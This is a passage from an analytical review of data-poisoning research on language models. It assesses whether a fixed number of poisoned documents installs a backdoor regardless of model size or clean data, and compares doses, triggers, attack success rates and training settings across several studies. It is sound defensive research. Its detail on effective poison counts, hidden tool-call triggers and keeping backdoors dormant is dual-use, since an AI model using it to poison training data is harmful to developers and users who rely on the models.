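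- Twelve independent runs give ±0.09 and would pass comfortably with any fitted exponent up to about 0.14 in either direction.

A twofold margin may be too strict for this subject. Someone who can publish 250 web pages can probably publish 500, so a defender might only care about tenfold changes. Over the range from 600 million to a trillion parameters, a tenfold margin allows exponents up to 0.31, and the doses alone limit the exponent to 0.30. If the power law holds over that range, the experiment has nearly settled the order of magnitude of the number of poisoned documents needed.

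But an analyst who chooses the margin after seeing the results can pick one that gives the verdict they prefer, as the change from twofold to tenfold showed. Souly and colleagues set no margin for "near-constant", so their experiment cannot strictly pass or fail an equivalence test. A follow-up study could set the margin before training begins.

### The formulas in the paper's appendix

In one appendix, Souly and colleagues fit formulas for how the ASR depends on the number of training examples, n, and the number of poisoned examples, β. They used symbolic regression, in which an algorithm builds candidate formulas from basic operations (here addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms) and keeps improving the ones that fit. They then chose the simplest formula that had a small average error on held-out data. Each formula describes a single model, so none includes model size.

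| Setting | Fitted formula | β needed for 80% ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (an open model from Meta) | ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β) | 30 at n = 1,000; 34 at n = 100,000 |
| Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo | ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β) | 32 at n = 1,000; 37 at n = 100,000 |
| Continued pretraining of Pythia | ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β) | 3.2 at any n |

The last column is again this report's arithmetic. For Llama, setting the ASR to 0.8 and taking logarithms gives

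0.86^β × ln n = ln(0.86 / 0.8) ≈ 0.0723,

and taking logarithms once more gives

β = ln(ln n / 0.0723) / 0.151.

The dataset size appears inside two logarithms in the formula, so it has very little effect on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the dataset from a thousand examples to a million adds fewer than five poisoned ones. At a billion examples, the formula gives about 38, eight more than at a thousand.

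A billion examples is 10,000 times the largest dataset in the experiment, so that last figure is a long extrapolation. Souly and colleagues warn that many functions behave similarly within the range they studied, and that small changes to the data or the allowed operations can produce a different formula. For instance, a power law through the values at 1,000 and 100,000 examples has an exponent of about 0.02 and gives 42 poisoned examples at a billion. The two formulas give similar figures even at that size, so the choice between them matters less than whether either still holds there.

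The exact counts are less reliable than the overall pattern. The GPT-3.5-turbo formula gives 32 to 37 poisoned examples for an 80% ASR, but the paper's description of the experiments gives 50 to 90. Rounding may explain the difference. If the 0.9 in the formula were actually 0.95, the formula would give about 65 to 76. The Llama formula is also odd because it limits ASR to 86%, however many poisoned examples there are.

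For Pythia, the fitted formula does not contain n, and Souly and colleagues conclude that the ASR does not depend on dataset size, but it is unclear whether their runs could have shown such a dependence. They took three checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training), after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text, and trained each on ten entirely poisoned batches. All three reached a high ASR after four of these batches. The formula's 3.2 therefore makes sense only if β counts whole batches here, and each batch holds 1,024 examples.

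The clean data varied by only a factor of four. That was enough to detect a strong dependence, because proportional growth would have quadrupled the number of poisoned batches and square-root growth would have doubled it. But it was far too little to detect a dependence like the one in the Llama formula. If the constant in the Pythia formula were replaced by 1/n, a fourfold increase in clean data would raise the number of poisoned batches required by less than a tenth of a batch, and the researchers could only count whole batches.

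Their other Pythia runs varied the mixture of clean and poisoned examples over a much wider range, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. But all of those runs started from the checkpoint at 71,000 batches and lasted 300 steps, so the total text the model had seen differed by less than half a percent between runs. The lack of n in the Pythia formula is therefore compatible with the weak dependence on n found in fine-tuning, where the researchers varied the dataset size a hundredfold.

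## Experiments that change the clean data and keep the model fixed

If the count rule is right, adding clean data to a model's training should not change how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. Testing this in pretraining takes a lot of compute, and the four-size experiment varied the clean data only fourfold, on its two smallest models. Fine-tuning takes much less compute, and Souly and colleagues used it to vary the clean data a hundredfold. Two later papers report similar tests with other behaviours. The amount of clean data mattered little in most of these tests, but the number of poisoned examples needed differed enormously between setups.

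### A hundredfold range in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The training data contained harmless instructions paired with ordinary answers, harmful requests paired with refusals, and poisoned examples, which paired a harmful request and the trigger with a harmful answer. The clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and each result is the median of five runs. The attack success rate (ASR) depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The paper's fitted formula gives 30 to 34 poisoned examples for an ASR of 80%, which is about 3% of the smallest dataset and 0.03% of the largest.

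However, most of the clean data in this test had little to do with the backdoor. Only the refusals directly oppose it, and the researchers always included exactly as many refusals as poisoned examples. The test therefore shows that harmless instructions don't dilute the backdoor. A developer's safety training supplies refusals, and the test can't show whether a hundred times as many of them would dilute it.

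The German-answer backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo is a better test in this respect. Every clean example was an English question with an English answer, and every poisoned example was a similar question with the trigger added and a German answer, so all the clean data contrasted with the poison. The 50 to 90 poisoned examples that took the ASR past 80% made up 5–9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest. However, the researchers repeated few runs. With 100,000 examples, they ran most poison counts once, and only 40, 50 and 60 twice. They also note that their clean questions were much less varied than pretraining text.

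Souly and colleagues also planted the harmful-compliance backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. Changing the clean data again made little difference, but the model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so they could not tell whether the cause was the model's size, the learning rate or the training method.

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, report a similar pattern for poison that contains no harmful answers. Their poisoned examples pair a harmful request and a trigger word with the single word "Sure". With about 50 of these in the dataset, Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters began nearly every response to a triggered request with "Sure", and went on to give a harmful answer in 60–80% of cases. Without the trigger, the 1-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time. The threshold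 stayed near 50 as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

This result is only a partial replication, because Tan and colleagues used the same 8-billion-parameter model and learning rate as Souly and colleagues, and also matched each poisoned example with a refusal. Any peculiarity of that setup would affect the results of both papers.

### Sparse and dense poison in pretraining

The Pythia runs with different mixtures of clean and poisoned data also used the German backdoor, in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The average batch contained about one poisoned example at the lowest poisoning rate, 0.1%, and 51 at the highest, 5%. After the same number of poisoned examples, ASRs were similar across runs, even though the models at the lowest rate had by then trained on about 50 times as many clean examples since the checkpoint as those at the highest.

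All these runs started from the same checkpoint, so they mainly test the effect of the clean text between poisoned examples. If the model partly forgot the backdoor while training on that text, sparser poison should have required more poisoned examples. The researchers saw no sign of this over a fiftyfold range of poison density.

Souly and colleagues found an exception in separate runs where they poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in a batch. The attacker needed more poisoned examples when the batches were denser. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. The model is updated once per batch, so 500 poisoned examples in a single batch contribute to only one update, while the same 500 spread over 50 batches contribute to 50. They leave this idea for further work, but expect realistic attacks to be too sparse for the effect to matter, which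 seems right for web pages scattered through a pretraining corpus.

The explanation also fits the large gap between the two German backdoors. GPT-3.5-turbo was trained on one example at a time and needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples. Pythia reached a high ASR after four entirely poisoned batches, or 4,096 examples. Pythia therefore used roughly 45 to 80 times as many examples to learn much the same behaviour, but in far fewer adjustments. Density may account for only part of the gap, since the models, learning rates and form of the poisoned text also differed.

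### A backdoor that needed about a thousand examples

*SilentCall* is the most thorough of these tests in one way, because it varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, to make a hidden tool call whenever the system date fell in a particular year. Each poisoned example was a copy of a clean conversation with the date changed and the hidden call added, so the clean examples contrasted with the poison as directly as possible. The 161 runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The researchers counted the backdoor as installed if the ASR reached 90%.

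Success became common only from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The researchers base their case for the count rule partly on the fact that success did not rise steadily with the poisoned share:

| Poisoned share of the data | Runs that installed the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 |

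This table is poor evidence against the rate rule. Success rises with the poisoned share from none of the runs to all of them, except for a dip at 35–45% that could easily be chance with only 17 runs. We would expect this rise under either rule, because the clean data varied only fourfold and runs with more poisoned examples usually had a higher poisoned share too. Comparing particular runs does favour the count rule. All the runs with fewer than 750 poisoned examples failed, even at shares of up to 49%, while two runs with more poisoned examples succeeded at a share of 15–25%.

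The reliable threshold may be above 2,000 poisoned examples, not 750 or 1,000, at least for the amount of clean data tested here. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with ASRs of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%, so two missed the 90% mark. The researchers sensibly decline to estimate the probability of success for each combination, since two successes in four runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. A developer watching the training loss would not have noticed the difference, because the four final losses were within 0.007 of one another.

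A shortage of adjustments is probably not the main reason this backdoor needed so many more examples than the others. Poisoned examples made up a large share of the data in most runs, and more than half in some, so each batch held many of them and the model made fewer adjustments per poisoned example. But a run with nearly 750 poisoned and 795 clean examples, in batches of 32 and with two passes through the data, still makes about 97 adjustments, and nearly all of them involve poison. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to answer in German in 50 to 90 adjustments.

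The behaviour itself seems a likelier explanation, because the model has to produce an exact command at the right point in a conversation and tell the trigger, an ordinary date, apart from other dates. This is still a guess, since the sweep covered only one behaviour, one trigger and one model. The researchers also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and that could have changed the number too.

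### What clean data does change

The amount of clean data in *SilentCall* had a large effect on how often the model made the hidden call without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model usually learned the call but made it with or without the trigger. Among models with the backdoor installed, the median rate of untriggered calls was 94% with 795 clean examples and 0.3% with 3,181. A model that makes the call nearly every time does not have a backdoor in the usual sense, and its developer would soon notice. In this range, an attacker who wants the behaviour to stay hidden needs enough clean data as well as enough poison.

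Tan and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in GPT-3.5-turbo. When they kept the number of poisoned examples fixed and increased the dataset from 1,000 to 2,500 examples, the share of harmful answers to prompts without the trigger fell from about 15% to nearly zero.

Clean data can even help install a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples that failed to install a backdoor on their own. The same examples produced a reliable backdoor once the researchers mixed in clean examples with the same task and format. Their explanation is that when every example shows the planted behaviour, nothing ties that behaviour to the trigger specifically, whereas clean examples show that it is absent without the trigger. So where clean data is scarce, adding more of it could lower the number of poisoned examples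 needed, which neither the rate rule nor the count rule predicts. Pretraining is probably well outside this range, since even the smallest model in the four-size experiment was trained on overwhelmingly clean text.

The order of the data also matters. Souly and colleagues placed all the poisoned examples, with their matching refusals, at either the start or the end of Llama's fine-tuning. Poisoning at the start mostly failed because the clean training that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Poisoning at the end worked well with 100 or more poisoned examples, but 20 were too few. The number needed at the end was lower after 1,000 clean examples than after 10,000.

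This is an exception to the count rule, and Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for it. They suspect that harmless fine-tuning shifts the parameters in a way that makes the backdoor harder to learn. When they lowered the learning rate steadily during training, poisoning at the end stopped working, presumably because the last adjustments were too small. Spreading the poisoned examples evenly through training worked best in their tests, and they consider it the most plausible arrangement in practice.

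Research on memorisation also gives some reason for caution. *Hubble* (2025) is a set of language models built to study how well models memorise passages that researchers insert into the training data. In the main experiment, the researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on both 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with and without the insertions. They describe the experiment as formally establishing "dilution", which means that an inserted passage has less effect as the rest of the data grows. Learning a backdoor differs from memorising a passage because hundreds of varied documents all teach the same response to the same trigger. But if clean text dilutes memorised passages and not backdoors, that difference needs an explanation.

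The design of *Hubble* would also suit a poisoning study. Researchers could plant a backdoor in two 8-billion-parameter models, one trained on 100 billion tokens and the other on 500 billion. This would extend the pretraining test of clean data to a model four times as large as any the four-size experiment used for that test.

### How far the threshold moves between setups

The table compares the number of poisoned examples needed in each setup.

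| Study | Model | Planted behaviour | Range of clean data | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 600M and 2B | Gibberish | Fourfold (6–24 billion and 20–80 billion tokens) | More than 100, at most 250 |
| Souly and colleagues, resumed pretraining | Pythia 6.9B | Switch to German | Fourfold (35,000–142,000 earlier batches) | About 4,100, in fully poisoned batches |
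| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Compliance with harmful requests | 1,000–100,000 examples | 30–34 (from the fitted formula) |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | GPT-3.5-turbo | Answers in German | 1,000–100,000 examples | 50–90 |
| Tan and colleagues, fine-tuning | Llama 1B and 8B | "Sure", often followed by a harmful answer | 1,000–10,000 examples in total | About 50 |
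| Tan and colleagues, fine-tuning | GPT-3.5-turbo | "Sure" alone | 1,000–2,500 examples in total | About 50 |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | Qwen3-4B | Hidden tool call | 795–3,181 examples | At least 750, often 1,000 or more |

The number of poisoned examples needed varies more than a hundredfold between rows, but the amount of clean data had little visible effect on it within each row. Some of that variation comes from the units, since a poisoned pretraining document contains 1,680 tokens on average and a poisoned answer in the study by Tan and colleagues is a single word. Even so, there is no reason in the table to treat 250 as special, since it was just the middle of three doses in one experiment.

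The threshold also depends on what the researchers count as success. In GPT-3.5-turbo, about 50 poisoned examples were enough to make the model answer "Sure", but it then stopped writing. Tan and colleagues saw almost no harmful answers even with 400 poisoned examples, so by that measure the attack failed. The content of the training data matters too. When they removed all harmful requests from it, the model needed about 150 poisoned examples, instead of about 50, to say "Sure" reliably. Harmful answers then reached only about 20% in the smaller Llama model.

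Learning rate may be the most important of the ordinary training settings. Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo using 1,000 examples and a range of learning-rate multipliers, which scale the service's default rate. Lowering the multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% ASR from 20 to 90, a 4.5-fold increase. Changing the amount of data a hundredfold changed the number needed by less than a factor of two. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

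The Pythia runs did not show the same effect. When Souly and colleagues repeated their test of three checkpoints at each checkpoint's original learning rate, the model needed roughly as many poisoned batches as it had at a single low rate. But they could count only whole batches of 1,024 examples, and the results at the highest rate were noisy, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

The learning rate also complicates the claim that the threshold does not depend on clean data. Souly and colleagues rightly kept the learning-rate setting fixed as they added data, to isolate the effect of the data, but developers can change both together. According to Tan and colleagues, OpenAI's fine-tuning service by default sets the learning rate partly by dataset size. If a larger dataset comes with a lower rate, an attacker will need more poisoned examples as the clean data grows, even if the clean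 data does not dilute them.

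## Experiments in which model size changes the outcome

Adding clean data seems to matter little for a given model. The count rule also implies that model size doesn't matter, but the evidence on this is less uniform. Several studies that compared sizes found clear differences, not all in the same direction.

The interpretation of these comparisons depends on how the training data changes with model size. If every model is trained on the same data, the poison count and the poisoning rate are both fixed, and any difference comes from the models. If larger models get more clean data but no more poison, as in the four-size experiment, the comparison tests the combined effect of size and dilution. If the data grows and the poisoning rate stays fixed, larger models are also trained on more poison.

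### Agents trained on the same poisoned data

Hu and colleagues pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, built like the Qwen3 models, on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, with a poisoning rate of 0.1%. They then used poison-free post-training to turn each model into an agent that handles requests by writing commands for the user's computer. This post-training consisted of fine-tuning on more than 140,000 examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning (practice on tasks with automatic scoring).

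The researchers measured how often the trigger produced the attacker's command by running about 1,000 triggered prompts 32 times each on three models of each size with different seeds. The table shows the averages after post-training, with the range across seeds in brackets.

| Trigger and measure | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path, at least one success in 32 attempts | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) |
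| File path, success per attempt | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, at least one success in 32 attempts | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |
| Rare string, success per attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues prefer to measure whether an attack succeeds at least once in 32 attempts, because a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is a sensible measure of risk, but it makes the effect of model size look smaller. With the file path as trigger, the success rate per attempt was about 70 times as high at 4B as at 0.6B, while the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts was only seven times as high.

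Results varied a lot between seeds. With the file path, the worst 4B model did better than the best 1.7B model, so the increase from 1.7B to 4B is fairly secure, but the 0.6B and 1.7B ranges overlap. With the rare string, the 1.7B range overlaps both of the others, and there is only a small gap between the 0.6B and 4B ranges.

The paper's claim that success rises steadily with size in every configuration is a little too strong. With a less effective kind of poisoned document and the rare string, success ended at 0.0% at all three sizes. There was also no steady trend before post-training. The models in the table then had 32-attempt figures of 8.0%, 2.9% and 30.2% with the file path, and 0.4%, 1.1% and 0.4% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues explain that a model fresh from pretraining has not yet learned the chat format that the test uses. It is therefore unclear from the early figures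 whether larger models learned the backdoor better or only kept it better, although the researchers suspect that they kept it better.

Two design details affect how far the trend might extend. Every size was trained on 100 billion tokens, so the ratio of data to parameters fell as size increased, from about 167 tokens per parameter for the 0.6B model to 25 for the 4B model. All three sizes also had the same peak learning rate, which makes the comparison cleaner. Developers commonly use lower rates for larger models, and with those rates the advantage of attacking a larger model could be smaller.

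### The same agents with less poison

The main runs used far more poison than the 250 documents of the four-size experiment. In a later run, 50,000 documents made up 0.01% of the 100 billion tokens, or about 200 tokens per document. At that length, the main runs must have used around 500,000 documents.

Hu and colleagues also trained models with fewer poisoned documents. Each model in these runs was trained on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text for its size, which makes the runs the closest later test of the count rule. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts after post-training. Each figure comes from a single run, and a dash means the researchers report no run.

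| Poisoned documents | Trigger | 0.6B, 15 billion tokens | 1.7B, 40 billion tokens | 4B, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | File path | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | Rare string | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 2,500 | File path | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 2,500 | Rare string | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | Rare string | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

The attack failed with 250 documents wherever the researchers tried it. Comparing it with the gibberish backdoor is slightly unfair, because the gibberish documents were about eight times as long. But 2,500 of the shorter documents contain roughly as much text as 250 of the longer ones, and they also had almost no effect. The 1.4% at 4B amounts to about 22 malicious commands in 32,000 attempts, though the same model produced none without the trigger.

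The figure of 250 poisoned documents does not carry over to this behaviour, at least after post-training. The failures don't show whether the threshold depends on model size, because if every dose was far below the threshold, the results would be close to zero at every size, whether the threshold rises, falls or stays the same as models grow.

The runs with 50,000 documents are more informative but hard to interpret. The count rule predicts similar results at all three sizes. The rate rule predicts a steady fall, because the poisoned share drops from 0.07% at 0.6B to 0.01% at 4B. The actual results of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% match neither prediction.

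Chance is probably a large part of the explanation. In the main experiment, the attack succeeded on only 0.3–9.4% of prompts in 1.7B models trained on about ten times as many poisoned documents, at four times the rate, and less poison is unlikely to make the attack stronger. Hu and colleagues likewise attribute the odd order of the two 4B results, 1.4% with 2,500 documents and 0.8% with 50,000, to noise from single seeds.

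The low-dose runs weaken the paper's conclusion that further scaling may make models more vulnerable. The evidence for that conclusion comes from runs with a poisoning rate of 0.1%. With 50,000 documents, the 4B model did barely better than the 0.6B model, although it was also trained on almost seven times as much text. A useful next step would be to repeat those three runs with several seeds, which would take little compute.

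### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning experiments can include much larger models. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples at the same set of poisoning rates, so both the number and the proportion of poisoned examples were equal across model sizes. The lowest rate was 0.5%, or 25 poisoned examples.

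The researchers planted three behaviours: answering harmful questions, showing political bias, and writing insecure code as a backdoor. They scored how much of each behaviour a model had learned and estimated how the score changed with the logarithm of model size, controlling for the poisoning rate and the model series. In the table, a positive slope means that larger models learned more. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least that far from zero if size had no effect.

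| Behaviour | Slope after one pass through the data | Slope after five passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.037 (p = 0.033) | 0.063 (p = 0.001) |
| Political bias | 0.021 (p = 0.402) | 0.040 (p = 0.022) |
| Insecure-code backdoor | 0.017 (p = 0.175) | 0.024 (p = 0.129) |

Larger models were more susceptible on average, but the evidence is weakest for the only behaviour that is a backdoor. Its slope after five passes has a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.06, so model size could have no effect on it, or an effect nearly as strong as on harmful answers.

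Unlike in the other series, larger versions of Google's Gemma-2 seem to have been less susceptible, with an estimated probability that this is so of 96% for harmful answers and over 99.9% for political bias. When Bowen and colleagues left Gemma-2 out, the trend towards greater susceptibility in larger models was significant for all three behaviours, except for the backdoor after a single pass. They report results with and without Gemma-2, and the results with it are the better guide to models in general, because there is no independent reason to exclude it. They suggest that the cause may be distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), or that the smallest Gemma-2 is unusually easy to poison. If distillation is the cause, a developer's training method can reverse the effect of size.

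Bowen and colleagues measured how strongly a fixed dose affects a model, not how small a dose would be enough. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) did measure how small a dose was enough, but only for two sizes of Qwen 2.5. He used LoRA to train the models to recognise prompt injections, which are instructions slipped into an AI system's input to hijack it. The backdoor made a model label an injection as harmless when a particular citation came before it. He trained both sizes on the same 546 clean examples and added the poisoned examples to these.

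| Poisoned examples | ASR at 1.5B | ASR at 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% (one run) | 26% |
| 10 | 2% (one run) | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% (one run) |
| 23 | 92% | – |
| 25 | 100% (one run) | 100% (one run) |

Except where marked, these are averages over three seeds. Lelle calls an attack reliable when its average ASR is at least 90% and the seeds agree closely. By that standard, the 1.5B model needed 23 poisoned examples and the 7B model needed 15 or possibly fewer, since he tested nothing between 10 and 15.

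The difference is larger at an ASR of 50%. Interpolating between the tested doses gives about 18 examples for the 1.5B model and 6 for the 7B model, a scaling exponent of about −0.7. That is a much steeper fall than the −0.30 that the four-size experiment allows for its own backdoor. At a trillion parameters, the same exponent would put the requirement at a fifth of one example, so the decline must flatten somewhere between the tested models and the frontier.

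Model size may not explain the whole difference. LoRA adds parameters in proportion to the width of the model's layers, and the 7B model's layers are more than twice as wide as the 1.5B model's, so it also had more parameters to train. The number of trained parameters could matter, because halving the rank (the setting that controls how many parameters LoRA adds) on the 1.5B model cut the average ASR at 25 poisoned examples from 100% to 53%.

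The model family matters as well. Three runs on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, each with 25 poisoned examples, had an average attack success rate of 71%, but one reached only about 30%. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters both needed about 50 examples. Larger models probably learn somewhat faster from poisoned fine-tuning data, but estimating a general exponent would require testing more than two sizes of one family.

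### A preference that larger models lost

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* provides the main contrary case. In its training experiments, the researchers planted a preference for one of two competitors, such as Citroën over Renault. The preference needs no trigger, so it is not a backdoor. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

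This experiment used models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla-optimal ratio. The poisoning rate was the same for every size, so the largest model was trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the poison raised the score by 18.6 percentage points in the 65M model and 19.0 in the 1.3B model, compared with clean models of the same sizes. After instruction tuning on clean data, the increases were 7.4 and 2.6 points, so 40% of the increase remained at 65M and 14% at 1.3B. At 709M, 4% remained. At a rate of 0.001%, 60–66% remained in the three smallest models, but only 14% and 21% in the two largest.

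The larger models lost more of the preference even though they were trained on more poison. To compare sizes at similar poison counts, one can pair a smaller model with one roughly ten times as large that was trained at a tenth of the poisoning rate. The poisoned token counts in the table are calculated from the poisoning rates and the 40 training tokens per parameter.

| Smaller model | Larger model | Poisoned tokens | Increase before instruction tuning | Increase after instruction tuning |
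|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M at 0.01% | 709M at 0.001% | 260,000 and 284,000 | 9.5 and 11.1 points | 5.5 and 1.5 points |
| 150M at 0.01% | 1.3B at 0.001% | 600,000 and 520,000 | 16.0 and 11.2 points | 5.3 and 2.3 points |
| 65M at 0.1% | 709M at 0.01% | 2.6 million and 2.8 million | 18.6 and 17.6 points | 7.4 and 2.7 points |
| 150M at 0.1% | 1.3B at 0.01% | 6.0 million and 5.2 million | 20.1 and 18.7 points | 5.6 and 3.3 points |

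Before instruction tuning, the results look much like what the count rule predicts. In three of the four pairs, the increases are within two points of each other, although the larger model had about ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data. The poisoning rate predicts the results less well, since the same rate of 0.001% gave an increase of 3.0 points at 65M and 11.1 at 709M. But the two pairs with the most poison are weak evidence, because the effect levels off at around 20 points, so any two models with enough poison would show similar increases.

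After instruction tuning, the larger model kept less of the preference in all four pairs. The paper's tables give no ranges across seeds, so differences of a point or two may be noise. At 0.1%, for instance, the 709M model kept less than the 1.3B model. But the decline from the smallest sizes to the largest also appears with two other formats of poisoned text, so it is unlikely to be noise.

### The stage at which size matters

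In both of these pretraining studies, the effect of model size was clearest after post-training, when larger agents kept more of the backdoor but larger chat models kept less of the planted preference. Before post-training, the preference was about equally strong across model sizes at similar poison counts, and the agents showed no steady trend with size. Souly and colleagues also tested their models straight after pretraining and found that size made almost no difference.

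It's hard to say why the directions differ, because the experiments have little in common. One behaviour has a trigger, which the clean post-training data presumably never contained, and the other affects ordinary answers. The agents learned from hundreds of thousands of varied documents, while each chat model saw the same 40 short exchanges repeatedly. Most of the chat models were also smaller than the smallest agent. Planting both behaviours in the same models, with the same post-training, would show whether the type of behaviour explains the difference in direction.

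Whether larger models are more or less vulnerable than small ones may even depend on the poisoning rate. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* reports how much poison worsens a model's predictions on clean text, which is a different outcome from a working backdoor. The researchers fitted a power law to the damage at different poisoning rates, and the curve was higher and steeper for larger models. A steeper curve falls faster as the rate drops, so if the fit held at very low rates, heavy poisoning would damage larger models more than small ones, but light poisoning would damage them less.

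The flat trend across model sizes for the gibberish backdoor is therefore a poor guide to how much of a backdoor a larger model would keep after post-training. Frontier models could be more vulnerable than small ones if the behaviour resembles the agent backdoor, or less vulnerable if it resembles the planted preference. The evidence on poisoned fine-tuning data suggests, on balance, that larger models are easier to poison.

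The largest models in the agent and preference studies have 4 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, respectively. Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter models appear to be the largest in any published pretraining experiment of this kind, but Bowen and colleagues poisoned models of up to 72 billion parameters during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but say they lacked the computing power to confirm this. Their trend covers less than a sevenfold range of model sizes and is clear at only one poisoning rate, so it supports a forecast about frontier models less strongly than the four-size result, which covers a 22-fold range.

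## Theories of why a fixed count could be enough

Souly and colleagues measured a nearly flat trend but did not establish its cause. This makes extrapolation uncertain, because explanations that fit the four tested sizes equally well can imply different results for a model trained on a hundred times as much text. One explanation is that clean text never pairs a rare trigger with a different response, and another is that the effects of more data and larger models cancel out. Under either explanation, the trend could stop being flat if models forget one poisoned document before they reach the next.

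### A trigger that clean text never contradicts

The simplest explanation, given by the commenter SoftTalker in a Hacker News discussion of the study, is that the size of the training set doesn't matter if the trigger appears only in the attacker's documents. Everything the model learns about what follows the trigger then comes from those documents, whether the rest of the data is 12 billion tokens or 30 trillion.

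A trigger that is common in clean text is different, because each clean occurrence is evidence that ordinary text follows it. Suppose a string occurs in clean text once in every 10 billion tokens. The table compares those occurrences with 250 poisoned documents that each contain the string once.

| Training tokens | Clean occurrences | Poisoned share of all occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | about 1 | 99.5% |
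| 260 billion | 26 | 91% |
| 30 trillion | 3,000 | 8% |

A string this rare would seem to be absent from the data of all four tested models, so 250 documents might work equally well in each. At 30 trillion tokens, clean uses of the string would outnumber poisoned ones twelve to one. Matching the clean uses would take 3,000 poisoned documents, and that number would grow in proportion to the data. So for a common trigger, poisoning again requires a fixed rate, but the rate that matters is the poisoned share of the trigger's occurrences, which is much higher than the poisoned share of the whole dataset.

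This counting is crude, because a model can use the surrounding text to tell poisoned uses of a trigger from clean ones. Common triggers may also have advantages. In Hu and colleagues' agent experiments, ordinary file paths worked far better than a rare string, but those runs used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, enough to outweigh a great many clean uses. Nearly all their runs with fewer documents failed, so it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed for a file path trigger grows with the data.

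Another commenter in the thread pointed out that an attacker can avoid the competition by inventing a string that nobody uses. But no ordinary user will type that string, so the attacker also has to get it in front of the deployed model, perhaps in a document that the model reads.

If the trigger never appears in the clean data, this explanation predicts that the threshold count does not rise as clean data is added, at any ratio of tokens to parameters. It predicts nothing about the effect of model size, so it explains the flat trend only if models of all sizes also learn from each poisoned document at about the same speed.

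Some of the results of Souly and colleagues don't fit the strict version. After a few fully poisoned batches, their Pythia model sometimes switched to German after strings that only looked like the trigger. Further clean pretraining quickly corrected this, although the look-alikes were presumably no more common in the clean text than the trigger was. Clean text can apparently change how a model responds to strings that the text never includes, probably because the same parameters handle many different inputs. The Llama runs in which late poisoning needed more examples after more clean fine-tuning also support this.

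Researchers could test this explanation directly by adding clean text that they have confirmed doesn't contain the trigger. If the threshold rose substantially, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete. They could also run the reverse test, placing the trigger in clean documents at a fixed rate to see whether the threshold starts to grow with the amount of data. None of the experiments described so far did this in pretraining.

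### Dilution and faster learning may cancel

One formula describes the cancellation that Souly and colleagues suggested, between dilution by extra clean data and faster learning in larger models:

threshold count = c × D^b / P^a

Here D is the number of training tokens, P is the number of parameters and c is a constant. The exponent b measures dilution, and a measures how much less poison a larger model needs. In a Chinchilla-optimal series, D is 20 × P, so the threshold is proportional to P^(b − a) and stays constant only if a equals b.

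I see no obvious reason for a and b to be exactly equal, but a small difference would be hard to notice and would change the extrapolation little. If b exceeded a by 0.05, the threshold would rise by 17% from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and by another 24% up to a trillion.

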